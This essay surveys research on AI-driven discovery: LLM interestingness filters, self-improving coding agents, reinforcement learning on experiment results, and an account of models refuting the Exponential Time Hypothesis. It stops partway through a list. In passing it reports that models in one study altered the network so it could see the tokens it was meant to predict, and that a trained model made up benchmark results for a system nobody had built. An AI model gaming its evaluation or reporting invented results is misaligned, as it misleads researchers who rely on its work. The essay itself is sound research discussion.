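Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, proposed using a language model to decide which novelties are worth pursuing. People constantly write about what they find interesting or boring, so a model trained on their text should have absorbed those judgements. OMNI uses them to choose what a learning agent practises next:

1. The program estimates the agent's learning progress on each task by comparing its recent success rate with a slower-moving average. A task the agent has mastered, or never manages, shows little progress and gets little weight.
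2. A language model reads a list of tasks the agent already does well and labels the other tasks as interesting or boring.
3. The program multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001.
4. It rescales the weights to add up to one and uses them to draw the next task at random.

Suppose an agent is making equal progress on 10 interesting tasks and 90 boring ones. The filter raises the share of practice it spends on the interesting tasks from 10 per cent to about 99 per cent, and each boring task gets roughly one attempt in 10,000.

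Zhang and colleagues tried this in Crafter (a two-dimensional game like Minecraft), BabyAI (a grid world) and AI2-THOR (a simulated kitchen). Crafter had 15 interesting tasks, 90 boring ones and 1,023 that were impossible for the agent. In the kitchen, GPT-4 proposed the tasks itself and wrote code to check whether the agent had completed them. The table gives the median number of tasks learned over ten runs.

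| Setting | Random choice of task | Learning progress only | Learning progress and language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| BabyAI | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| AI2-THOR | 0 | 2 | 13 |

In Crafter, the full system learned 14 of the 15 interesting tasks, compared with 9 for learning progress alone. In Crafter and BabyAI, it did almost as well as a version in which the researchers supplied the correct labels.

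But those labels were easy to get right. Most of the boring tasks in Crafter were repeats, such as collecting seven pieces of wood instead of one, and further tests used combinations and synonyms of the interesting tasks. The experiments show that a language model can recognise redundancy, which would be useful in a laboratory, but not that it can tell a promising odd idea from a pointless one. In the kitchen, the other two methods drew on randomly generated tasks that were often too hard, so part of GPT-4's advantage was that it proposed feasible ones.

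### Environments written as code

*OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea by having language models write whole environments as code. In each cycle, a model reads a few similar tasks from an archive, including failed ones, and describes a new task. A model turns the description into a Python program that defines the simulated world, the reward and the test for success. A model then compares the task with its nearest neighbours in the archive and discards it if it isn't interestingly new. Otherwise, a simulated robot trains on the task, and the archive records whether the robot succeeded.

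In one run, the robot learned to cross a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments. The system then proposed a bridge with both, and the robot learned to cross that too. This is recombination, the second rung of the ladder of novelty. In a longer run of 200 cycles, the researchers assumed that the robot would succeed at every task. This run went further from its three starting tasks, which had no moving objects, and added buttons, levers and moving platforms.

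The tasks were less varied when Faldor and colleagues removed either the archive or the interest filter. The full system also produced the most tasks that the robot solved and a language model rated as interesting. This second comparison is partly circular, because only the full system had already used a language model to discard uninteresting tasks.

Faldor and colleagues couldn't find the same environments online, though they can't rule out similar ones in the training data. They think a growing archive of discoveries in the prompt could take the model's sense of what is interesting well beyond human data, but they didn't test this. Every task ran in the same physics simulator, so the system could not depart from that simulator's physics.

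### New to whom?

Open-endedness, the property these systems aim for, depends on who is watching. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define it by how well an observer can predict what a system will produce. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting output number T after seeing the first t outputs. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

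- Novelty: for every t and every later T, there is a still later output T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T).
- Learnability: whenever t < t′ < T, ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T).

Suppose a student has read ten papers from another laboratory. The student predicts the twentieth paper with an error of 5 and the thirtieth with an error of 8, so the work is getting more surprising, which is the first condition. After the student reads five more papers, the error on the twentieth falls to 3, so the earlier papers help to explain the later ones, which is the second condition. A television showing random static fails the first condition because the observer soon learns that it is static, and after that it gets no more surprising. A television that keeps switching to arbitrary new channels fails the second because past channels don't help to predict the next.

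Hughes and colleagues conclude that a model trained on a fixed dataset isn't open-ended for any observer who can model that dataset. Such a model may still surprise a person for a long time, because nobody can remember that much text. They accept that new material in a model's prompt weakens this argument, since a model could recombine ideas indefinitely if something outside it checked the results.

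A language model trained on human text should be able to predict much of what a similar model proposes. As the observer, it would therefore find less novelty in those proposals, by this definition, than a person would. Yet LLM judges often rate such proposals as highly original, so asking a model whether an idea is new differs from measuring how well the model predicts it. An observer with fixed parameters also can't learn from earlier outputs unless they are in its prompt. OMNI-EPIC includes some of them from its archive.

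Under the definition, the features an observer chooses to predict are the interesting ones. A model's choice of features comes largely from what people have written about. If nobody has discussed some regularity in a set of results, a model may treat it as noise.

*AutoDiscovery* (2025) describes a system that measures a language model's surprise more directly. The system repeatedly asks the model whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the results of a test on existing data, and rewards the search when the answers change a lot. If 3 of 30 answers were "true" before the test and 27 of 30 were afterwards, the search has found a surprising result. The expectations that the model learned from the literature are useful here because, as Kuhn argued, a firm expectation makes a contrary result stand out. But the system can only test a hypothesis that somebody has stated, and a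 faulty analysis can also produce a surprising result.

*Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that such a system must update the model's starting beliefs with the results of earlier tests. Otherwise the search could be rewarded fifty times for versions of the same surprising result.

### What the filter throws away

A learned filter makes an unbounded search manageable by discarding nearly everything, including whatever people haven't yet learned to find interesting. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (Gangloff, 2026) gives evidence of where this does the most harm. It uses Mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics whose contributors list the main theorems and definitions in each file, and tests how well several signals pick out the listed items. The table gives the chance that each signal ranks a listed item above an unlisted one, so guessing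 would score 50 per cent.

| Signal | Main theorems (per cent) | Main definitions (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Features available at once, such as length and what the item builds on | 78 | 61 |
| A language model's rating | 76 | 55 |
| How much later work uses the item | 58 | 68 |

A theorem's importance is largely visible as soon as somebody proves it, and knowing how it was later used does not improve the prediction. Later use reveals more about the importance of a definition, and the language model's rating of definitions was barely better than guessing. Definitions are closer to frameworks than theorems are, because they set the terms in which people ask later questions.

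The model was Qwen2.5-32B, from 2024, and a current one might do better. Most definitions in Mathlib also formalise concepts that mathematicians already knew, so the test is weak evidence about concepts that are new to everyone. But Gangloff found that the model beat the other signals at picking theorems for curated lists because it knew the canon, the results that people teach and survey as landmarks, and a new concept is not yet part of the canon.

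A productive finding can look dull for years, as happened with CRISPR, now a tool for editing genes. In 1987, Yoshizumi Ishino was studying an enzyme gene in the bacterium *E. coli* when he found a series of repeated DNA sequences outside the genes. According to *From Origin to the Present*, a review of the technology, the repeats attracted little interest at the time. In the early 2000s, Francisco Mojica searched databases for the short stretches of DNA between such repeats and found that one matched a virus that the bacterium carrying it could resist.

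Mojica and colleagues then examined about 4,500 of these stretches and found 88 that resembled known DNA, 47 of them from viruses that infect bacteria. They inferred that the repeats were part of an immune system. *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* recounts that highly cited journals rejected their paper before a lesser-known one published it in February 2005. *Evo-Inspired Engineering of Radical Phenotypes and Emergent Traits* describes how Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna shared the 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for later discoveries about the system.

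A language model trained on the biology of 1990 would have had little reason to pick these repeats from the many oddities in bacterial DNA, and even less if it were looking for ways to edit human genes. By 2004, Mojica's match was a strong argument, and a model reading the manuscript might have rated it more highly than the editors did. But at the earlier stage of choosing what to study, a model's sense of what is interesting would have led it to dismiss the database search as not worth running.

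But people remember CRISPR because it turned out well. If a filter rejects 10,000 observations as dull and only one of them would have led to something like CRISPR, it is right 99.99 per cent of the time. Human taste doesn't always dismiss oddities, either. *How should novelty be valued in science?* credits molecular biologists with a knack for spotting small irregularities that lead to breakthroughs, such as the oddly coloured corn that revealed pieces of DNA moving around the genome. A model's training text includes such stories, but they are mostly about irregularities that proved important.

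### Keeping ideas that look dull

One remedy is to test some rejected ideas at random. If a laboratory runs 1,000 experiments a month, uses 5 per cent of them to test random rejects, and one reject in 10,000 is productive, it will wait an average of 200 months, nearly 17 years, for a success. With a hundred times as many experiments, the wait falls to two months. Random choice is most useful when experiments are cheap enough to run in large numbers and a success is easy to recognise. CRISPR would have been hard to recognise, since the repeats alone gave no sign of what they were for.

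An archive lets a search return to results that looked unpromising. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program while its language model stays the same. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a version from the archive, and that version studies its own test logs, proposes an improvement and edits its code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent. The system favours high-scoring versions with few offspring, but it can pick any version in the archive.

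The agent's success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Two of the best version's ancestors had scored lower than their parents. A system that always built on the best version so far would have abandoned that line.

A system without an archive made much less progress, but it always built on its latest working version, however bad. The comparison doesn't show that keeping a full archive is better than going back to the best version. Throughout, "better" also meant better on a fixed benchmark. The improvements were sensible and familiar, such as viewing files by line, or making several attempts at a problem and having a model choose the best.

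Later systems change how they value what is in the archive. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the performance of a clade, meaning a version and its descendants. This suits stepping stones, which are valuable for what they lead to. Gangloff similarly suggests that an agent exploring mathematics could keep a new definition provisionally and judge it by its use. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) also reuses evidence from one line of descent to improve another, which avoids extra tests.

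A finding can exist for a long time before later work builds on it. Friedrich Miescher isolated DNA in 1869, but *Principles of scientific research conduct, peer review, and publication* notes that its significance remained unknown for 75 years because biologists thought proteins carried inheritance. An archive would have preserved the finding without giving anyone a reason to go back to it.

Developers can also update the filter. *Learning Interestingness in Automated Mathematical Theory Formation* (2025) reports that few of the interestingness measures written by GPT-4o did better than random choice at guiding a program to mathematical concepts. Measures that an evolutionary search had improved using results did much better. But the program earned its reward by rediscovering known concepts. This trains a filter to find what people came to value, which may not help with a concept that nobody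 has valued yet.

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) describes a system in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents they score. The objective can change between stages of the search but not within one. On two benchmarks, the system's coding agents did better than a baseline with a fixed objective. The method also extends to papers and proofs, which no fixed benchmark can score directly. Real tests can correct an evaluator that goes wrong in coding, but without such tests in paper writing, agents and evaluators could drift together towards papers that only those evaluators rate highly.

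In the OMNI paper, Zhang and colleagues expect something similar to happen to any filter a system optimises against, and propose correcting the filter with human feedback. That should keep the search from drifting into nonsense, but it also ties the filter more closely to what people currently find interesting. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) takes the opposite approach and looks for coherent research directions that existing researchers are unlikely to think of. But an LLM judge of coherence could still reject a new framework as unsound.

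Using several judges helps only if they detect different things. *A Matter of Interest* (2025) examines whether pooling language models brings their judgements of mathematics problems closer to people's, but matching current taste more closely wouldn't recover what people now overlook. In Gangloff's study, two language models from different companies agreed closely. Combining one of them with simple measurements of each theorem worked better, raising the score for main theorems from 76 to 81 per cent.

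Adding people might bring less variety than hoped. Gangloff found that a single set of preferences accounted for 91 to 99 per cent of the predictable part of three groups' choices of theorems. Individual authors also had stable tastes of their own, but these had little effect compared with the shared preferences.

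## Can reinforcement learning on research results take a model beyond its training data?

Reinforcement learning on research results can in principle take a model beyond its training data, because a measured result doesn't depend on what the literature says. But so far this kind of training has mostly made models better at finding familiar kinds of solution, and in one direct test on AI research it made a model's ideas more alike. The outcome depends largely on which results are rewarded and whether the model ever tries unusual ideas.

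### The hope, and the example of Go

Silver and Sutton propose rewarding AI for measured results instead of expert opinion. An execution reward applies this proposal to research ideas by implementing each idea, measuring how well it works, and using the result as a training signal. If an idea that contradicts every textbook lowers a network's error, training makes the model more likely to propose it. Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, points out that the methods for training AI are currently limited to those human researchers can find, and argues that AI can search a larger space of learning algorithms than people can by hand.

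The usual precedent is Go, where DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), used no human games. It started with random moves, learned only from the results of games against itself, and won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi.

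But Go suits this kind of learning unusually well. A player never has more than 361 places to put a stone, so a program that starts with random moves will soon try them all. A program that plays against itself also wins about half its games, however weak it is, so it always has some successes to learn from. A research agent chooses among all possible texts, nearly all of which are gibberish. It has to start from a language model to produce anything worth testing, so it starts with that model's prior. Most ambitious ideas fail, and each test can take hours.

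### Ideas that never come up

Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its base model, as they do in preference training. Let p(y) be the base model's probability for an idea y, q(y) its probability after training, r(y) its reward and β the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to maximise

Σ q(y) × [r(y) − β log(q(y)/p(y))]

The best possible policy, q\*, has the same form as in preference training:

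q\*(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all ideas, which makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why this policy is the best, rearrange the formula to get r(y) = β log(q\*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. Putting that into the first expression turns it into

β log Z − β Σ q(y) log(q(y)/q\*(y))

The sum in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when q and q\* are the same, so no other policy does better than q\*. An idea with a base probability of zero therefore still has a probability of zero after training, however large its reward.

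However, a language model hardly ever gives a text a probability of exactly zero, and the formula can make rare ideas far more likely. Suppose an idea has a probability of 1 in 10,000 and earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and β is 0.1. The formula multiplies the idea's probability by about 22,000, and after rescaling, the idea makes up 69 per cent of the model's output.

The real obstacle is sampling. Training can't apply the formula to every possible idea, so it draws a batch of ideas, scores them and adjusts the model. An idea with a probability of 1 in 10,000 has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing in a batch of 256, and a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 40 batches. For an idea with a probability of 1 in a million, the chance over 40 batches is only 1 per cent. These figures assume that the probabilities stay the same. If the early batches make common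 ideas more common, rare ones become even less likely to appear.

Rewarding one idea can also make others easier to reach. Suppose a model thinks of idea A once in 1,000 attempts and, when it already has A, thinks of idea B once in 1,000 attempts. At first, it reaches B about once in a million attempts. Once training has made A routine, the model needs only about 1,000 more attempts to find B. This works only if A itself earns a reward, and in Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments, stepping stones often didn't.

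### A test on real AI research

Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether reinforcement learning on research results can take a model beyond its training data in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*. They built a system that takes an idea in plain English, has a language model write the code, runs the experiment and returns a score.

Si and colleagues set two tasks. The first was to improve on GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, for training a small model to solve mathematics problems, scored by accuracy. The second was to speed up the training of a text predictor with 124 million parameters. They allowed any kind of idea, from a new setting to a new algorithm, but froze the evaluation settings and code because, during early development, models had repeatedly changed the network in ways that let it see the tokens it was supposed to predict.

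The researchers first tried evolutionary search, which leaves the language model unchanged and puts earlier ideas and their results in its prompt. In each round, the model combined the strengths of ideas that had beaten the starting program, and also proposed ideas unlike any it had been shown. At first, each method produced half of the new ideas, but in later rounds more of them came from combination. The table gives the best results after ten rounds.

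| Task | Starting program | Search | Best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on mathematics problems (per cent) | 48.0 | 69.4 | 68.8 |
| Training time for the text predictor (minutes) | 35.9 | 19.7 | 2.1 |

The human result for mathematics came from the best student on a Stanford course with the same assignment, and the human result for training time came from experts on a public leaderboard. Search slightly beat the student but was far behind the experts.

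The winning ideas were good engineering within the current framework. On the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler algorithm, without some of GRPO's corrections, worked better in this setting, and tuned it precisely. On the other task, Claude Opus 4.5 combined several changes to the network with tuned settings and a running average of the model's parameters. Only Opus kept improving throughout the search, while Sonnet and GPT-5 levelled off early. Without searching the literature, the models also proposed several ideas very similar to those in papers from the previous three months. This shows that they can work near the frontier of the field, but also that they pursue much the same ideas as other researchers.

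Si and colleagues then used the scores for reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. They trained Qwen3-30B, a smaller open-weight model, on batches of 256 ideas for the mathematics task and 128 for the text predictor. The average reward on the mathematics task rose from 0.253 to 0.343 over 40 rounds. For the text predictor, the reward was one divided by the loss after 25 minutes of training. Its average rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds. But the best reward in each batch fluctuated without a clear upward trend.

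The model had settled on two simple ideas for the text predictor: replacing the network's method of rescaling its internal signals with a similar, older one, and keeping a running average of the parameters. These two ideas made up 51 of the 128 in a batch at the start and 119 by the end. This resembles the mode collapse that preference training can cause when human raters favor familiar answers, but no human raters were involved here.

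### Why failed code favours simple ideas

An idea earned a reward of zero if its code failed to run. Suppose a simple idea runs 95 per cent of the time and, when it runs, reaches an accuracy of 0.49, barely above the starting program. Its average reward is 0.47. An ambitious idea that reaches 0.60 but runs only 40 per cent of the time averages 0.24. To match the simple idea, it would need an accuracy of 1.16, which is impossible because accuracy cannot exceed 1.

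The training records fit this explanation. Ideas that followed longer reasoning crashed more often, and the model's reasoning quickly became shorter during training. The final averages were still below what the unmodified starting programs would have earned, 0.480 for mathematics and about 0.307 for the text predictor. Much of the improvement could therefore have come from the model proposing fewer ideas that crashed.

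Runs often fail because of how an idea was coded rather than because of the idea itself. When Sonnet implemented its own ideas for the mathematics task, 84 per cent of them ran, but only 42 per cent did when GPT-5 implemented them. Better coding agents should therefore reduce the tendency towards simple ideas. A developer could also leave failed runs out of the calculation, but then nothing would discourage ideas that can't run at all.

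Si and colleagues briefly tried showing the model its earlier attempts, rewarding longer reasoning, and penalising repetition. None brought clear gains in the early rounds, so they stopped. The study doesn't show that search is better than reinforcement learning, because the search used much stronger models.

Simple ideas would still have an advantage if every program ran, because this training optimizes for a high average score. If one policy's ideas always score 0.5, and another's score 0.3 except for 1 in 100 that scores 0.9, the first has the higher average, 0.5 against 0.306. But in 128 tries the second has a 72 per cent chance of producing at least one idea that scores 0.9, which makes it the better choice for a laboratory that needs one breakthrough.

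A model that can propose both safe and risky ideas will tend to drift towards safe ones. Safe ideas score above average in every batch, so training keeps making them more likely. Risky ideas usually score only 0.3, so training makes them rarer. If a risky idea scores 0.9, training will reinforce it strongly, but by then the model may have almost stopped trying risky ideas.

### Does this training add abilities?

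Researchers have seen a similar pattern in mathematics and programming, and they disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. They usually test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves one problem in 20 per cent of attempts and another in 1 per cent. Training raises the first success rate to 90 per cent and lowers the second to zero. The average pass@1 rises from 10.5 to 45 per cent, but the average pass@256 falls from 96 to 50 per cent. The trained model is far more useful to someone who wants a single answer, but it can no longer solve the second problem.

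*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models on mathematics, programming and questions about images. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models on a single attempt, but the base models did better when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. The base models also assigned reasonably high probabilities to the trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues concluded that current training draws on reasoning the base model already has, unlike reinforcement learning in games such as Go, where agents discover new strategies. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, did add new reasoning.

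Lucky guesses complicate this test. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64 per cent chance of finding the right answer within 1,024 attempts. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one that studied weak-to-strong supervision) therefore counted an attempt as successful only if its reasoning was also correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning still outperformed its base model on two years of AIME problems, even with 1,024 attempts.

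Wen and colleagues used a language model with 8 billion parameters to judge the reasoning, though they checked some of its verdicts by hand. Yue and colleagues had also looked for lucky guesses by reading the base model's successful attempts at the hardest AIME problems it could solve. They found valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could classify. Wen and colleagues' programming results are harder to dismiss, because guessing rarely produces a program that passes every test. A trained model beat its predecessor on most versions of the programming benchmark, even when both were allowed many attempts. But that predecessor had already learned from a stronger model's solutions, so it wasn't a plain text predictor.

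Another reply is that earlier experiments stopped too soon. Mingjie Liu and colleagues suspected that other researchers had trained models on too few kinds of problem, and for too few steps for real exploration to begin. Wen and colleagues report that Liu's team found new patterns of reasoning after reinforcement learning in the 2025 paper *ProRL*, though pass@k also showed some loss of capacity.

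*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build a new ability out of steps the model can already do. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 30 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the hard problem 35 per cent of the time. Whether this is a new skill depends partly on how the term is defined, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never solved before. The same could happen in research, provided the model can practise the steps to a new framework separately.

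A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its attempts fail, because GRPO compares each attempt's reward with the group's average and the differences are all zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, dealt with this by finding problems at the edge of a model's ability and having a teacher model write solutions to 20 of them before each round of reinforcement learning. On average, pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This is good evidence that a model can get past its starting limits with a few example solutions, but nobody can write such examples in a framework that doesn't exist yet.

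Most of these experiments used models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them used problems with known answers. The distinction between new and existing abilities also matters less to a laboratory than to a theorist. If each experiment costs $1,000, an idea that turns up once in 256 attempts costs about $256,000 to find. If training makes the idea turn up in half of all attempts, finding it costs about $2,000, which is a large practical gain even if the base model could already have proposed it.

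### Rewarding the best attempt

If the average is the wrong target, developers can choose another one. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, did this with a method called TTT-Discover. It trains a model on a single problem and keeps only the best solution found, so it doesn't matter whether the model is any good at other problems afterwards. Apart from a constant factor, the method replaces the average reward with

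(1/c) × log(average of exp(c × reward))

When c is close to zero, this is the ordinary average, and as c grows it approaches the best possible reward. In the earlier example, the safe policy scores 0.5 for any c. The risky policy scores 0.31 when c is 1, 0.46 when c is 10 and 0.67 when c is 20, so it scores higher than the safe policy once c is large enough. Yuksekgonul and colleagues adjust c during training, because a large value makes early training unstable and a small one leaves too little to learn from later.

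The method also starts new attempts from earlier solutions, favouring those that score well or have led to good results, with a bonus for those it has rarely used. Using an open-weight model and about $500 of computing per problem, it improved the best known bounds on two mathematical problems and wrote a program for graphics chips that ran faster than any human entry in a competition. It did not beat the best known results on a third mathematical problem or in a second chip competition.

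Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. The table gives the running time of the best program each version found for one type of chip.

| Version | Running time (microseconds) |
|---|---|
| Full method | 1,203 |
| Fixed value of c | 1,484 |
| Average reward, with reuse of earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| No training, with reuse | 2,061 |
| Full training method, without reuse | 5,274 |
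| Average reward, without reuse | 5,329 |
| Independent attempts only | 5,352 |
| Best human program | 1,371 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the biggest difference. Even the new objective hardly improved on independent attempts without it. When earlier solutions were reused, training on the average reward helped only slightly, while training for the best result produced a program that beat the best human one. This was one task, and more tuning might have helped the weaker versions.

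The solutions were still mostly of familiar kinds. The competition's organisers described the chip program's strategy as similar to the best human solutions but better executed. A biologist who reviewed a program for cleaning up genetic data called its improvement simple and in line with the existing approach. Yuksekgonul and colleagues define a discovery as a solution that scores higher than the best known one, so a new research question can't count as a discovery. The method also needs a score that rises gradually with quality. They leave problems with pass-or-fail results or no automatic check to future work.

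A model trained to favour high scores may also abandon a promising idea that scores badly at first. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by adding a reward for curiosity. As the language model writes, a second network tries to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token. The model gets a bonus where the prediction is unusually poor, but only at tokens that weren't its first choice. On average over three runs, this beat the same training without curiosity on five of six mathematical problems and matched the best known result on the sixth. The programs were also more varied in structure.

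But a surprising token isn't necessarily part of a new idea, as Feng and colleagues acknowledge, and two programs can look very different while using the same approach. Their method also discards any group of attempts that all earn the same reward, so the curiosity bonus has no effect when every attempt scores zero, which is when a new direction would help most.

### Citations as a reward

Many research ideas cannot be tested quickly, so some developers reward ideas that resemble influential papers. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a judge to pick the more cited paper in each of 720,341 pairs matched by field and period. The best version was right 82.7 per cent of the time, and 83.1 per cent for papers published after its training data ended.

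They then trained a second model to propose ideas that a smaller version of the judge would rate highly. Three language models compared its ideas with those it had produced before training and chose the new ones 81.5 per cent of the time. But training with a judge that had not been trained on citations gave 73.0 per cent. Much of the gain may therefore come from writing that language models tend to rate highly, and nobody tested the ideas.

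Tong and colleagues also found that their judge could predict which papers got better reviews at a machine learning conference and which got more attention online. They take this as evidence of a general scientific taste. The result also suggests that researchers who cite papers, reviewers and online readers currently favour much the same work, so a model trained on any one group's choices may learn the same preferences.

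In *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) sorted computer science papers into five bands by citations per year. They trained a reward model to predict a paper's band from its research goal and idea. It was correct 48.0 per cent of the time, compared with 27.7 per cent for GPT-5. After reinforcement learning with this reward, a panel of language models considered 51.7 per cent of a model's ideas impactful, up from 30.7 per cent. The model always received its goal from an existing paper, so the training could not improve its choice of goals.

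In one example from Kale and colleagues, the trained model was asked for a better way to tell real faces from fake ones. It described a system that nobody had built and said that it achieved state-of-the-art performance on two benchmarks. They had tried to keep results out of the descriptions used for training, but the model still made some up, and the idea counted as impactful.

A judge trained on past citations will tend to favour ideas that resemble past successes. Kale and colleagues warn that citations may reflect "dominant research paradigms", and Tong and colleagues note that some papers become influential only after a slow start. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan had already found such a delay for highly novel papers. If models trained this way write a large share of future papers, and those papers cite one another, the next judge will favour the same kinds of ideas even more strongly.

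### What would a new framework earn at first?

A measured result avoids the problem of taste, but people who work in the current framework still choose what to measure. Si and colleagues scored ideas for the text predictor by its loss after 25 minutes of training on graphics chips. A good alternative to neural networks might need different hardware or years of refinement, so it would probably have received almost no reward.

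Suppose an established method scores 80 on a benchmark and improves by 0.2 points a month. A new approach starts at 60 and improves by 2 points a month, so it takes the lead after about 11 months. Any reward given in the first ten months favours the established method, and an objective that rewards the best result increases that advantage. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and c set to 20, TTT-Discover would give the new approach's starting score of 0.6 less than 2 per cent of the weight of the established method's 0.8. The formula encourages risky ideas that have a small chance of immediate success, but it almost eliminates ideas that need time to improve.

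Hand-designed features did better than neural networks on many of the standard computer vision tests until large collections of labelled photographs and faster chips became available. Neural networks then took over the field around 2012. A model trained on benchmark results from 2005 would have learned to avoid them.

A developer could reward the rate of improvement instead, which would favour the new approach from the first month. But many poor ideas also improve quickly when they start from a low level. The developer could also score ideas only on the cases that existing theories get wrong, such as Mercury's orbit under Newton's theory. Someone would then have to keep a record of the anomalies that most researchers prefer to set aside.

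## Have AI systems overturned assumptions that their fields relied on?

AI systems have overturned at least one such assumption. In October 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a premise behind hundreds of results in theoretical computer science. This is the best evidence against the view that a model trained on a literature can't get past the assumptions in it. But computer scientists had stated the hypothesis explicitly, called it unproved and agreed on what would refute it. There is much less evidence that AI can find and replace assumptions that nobody has written down.

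### A premise about hard problems

The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a logic puzzle. A formula lists conditions such as "a is true, or b is false, or c is true", each with up to three variables, and the task is to decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. Thirty variables allow 2^30 choices, about a billion, but good algorithms avoid trying every one. *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, an entry in a list of open problems, reports that the best known algorithm in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps for n variables. For 30 variables, that is roughly 3,000 steps, ignoring smaller factors.

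Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that growth of this kind is unavoidable. Their hypothesis, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow states it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), is that there is a constant c > 0 such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps. A running time of 1.307^n corresponds to a c of about 0.39. Researchers could hope to lower that value, but the hypothesis implied a limit above zero. The target in the open-problem entry was therefore a base smaller than 1.307, and the entry cited the hypothesis as the barrier to anything fundamentally faster.

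Researchers cared about 3-SAT mainly because they could convert its formulas into other problems. Suppose a program turns any formula into a network of friends that contains a large group of mutual friends exactly when the formula has a solution. A fast way to find such groups would then also solve 3-SAT quickly, so if 3-SAT can't be solved quickly, the groups can't be found quickly either. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) estimate in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* that "hundreds if not thousands" of results relied on the hypothesis in this way.

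None of this work had established that the Exponential Time Hypothesis was true. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Fortnow's co-blogger Bill Gasarch published some two-year-old notes on why theorists believe such conjectures. One conjecture is that no algorithm can find three numbers in a list that add up to zero much faster than the known ones do. Gasarch's reasons for believing it were that many people had looked for a much faster algorithm and failed, and that it was "just my opinion". A model trained on this literature would have been exposed to the Exponential Time Hypothesis mostly as a starting assumption in theorems.

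### How the models refuted it

According to the provenance statement for Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model used 14 million tokens of output to find the core algorithm on 16 October, with no human input. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. OpenAI dated its own preprint 17 October and announced the result on 26 October. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The statement doesn't describe Claude's prompt, so a person may have decided to doubt the hypothesis.

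Both algorithms take about

2^(C × n × log log n / √log n)

steps, where C is a constant. The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2^(cn) for every c > 0. It shrinks extremely slowly. If C were 1 and the logarithms were to base 2, the exponent would be n/2 for a formula with 2^256 variables, and n/16 for one with 2^65,536.

Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, explains how Anthropic's algorithm works. It counts the solutions of a formula by turning the count into what Majdoddin calls a clique sum. Imagine K nodes, with a string of bits on the link between every two of them. Each node has a table that gives a number for every combination of strings on its links. The answer is

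Z = Σ (product of the K table entries)

where the sum runs over every possible setting of all the strings. Three nodes with one bit per link have 3 bits, so there are only 8 products to add. Ten nodes with ten bits per link have 45 links and 450 bits, and adding 2^450 products is hopeless.

The algorithm gets round this in three steps:

1. It gives each node its own copy of every string on its links, and adds a test that the two copies on each link are equal. It then rewrites the product of many such tests as a sum of simpler terms, some with plus signs and some with minus signs, that add up to exactly the same thing.
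2. It works out each term separately. Every term is cheap if the tables are combined in the right order, and the best order differs from term to term.
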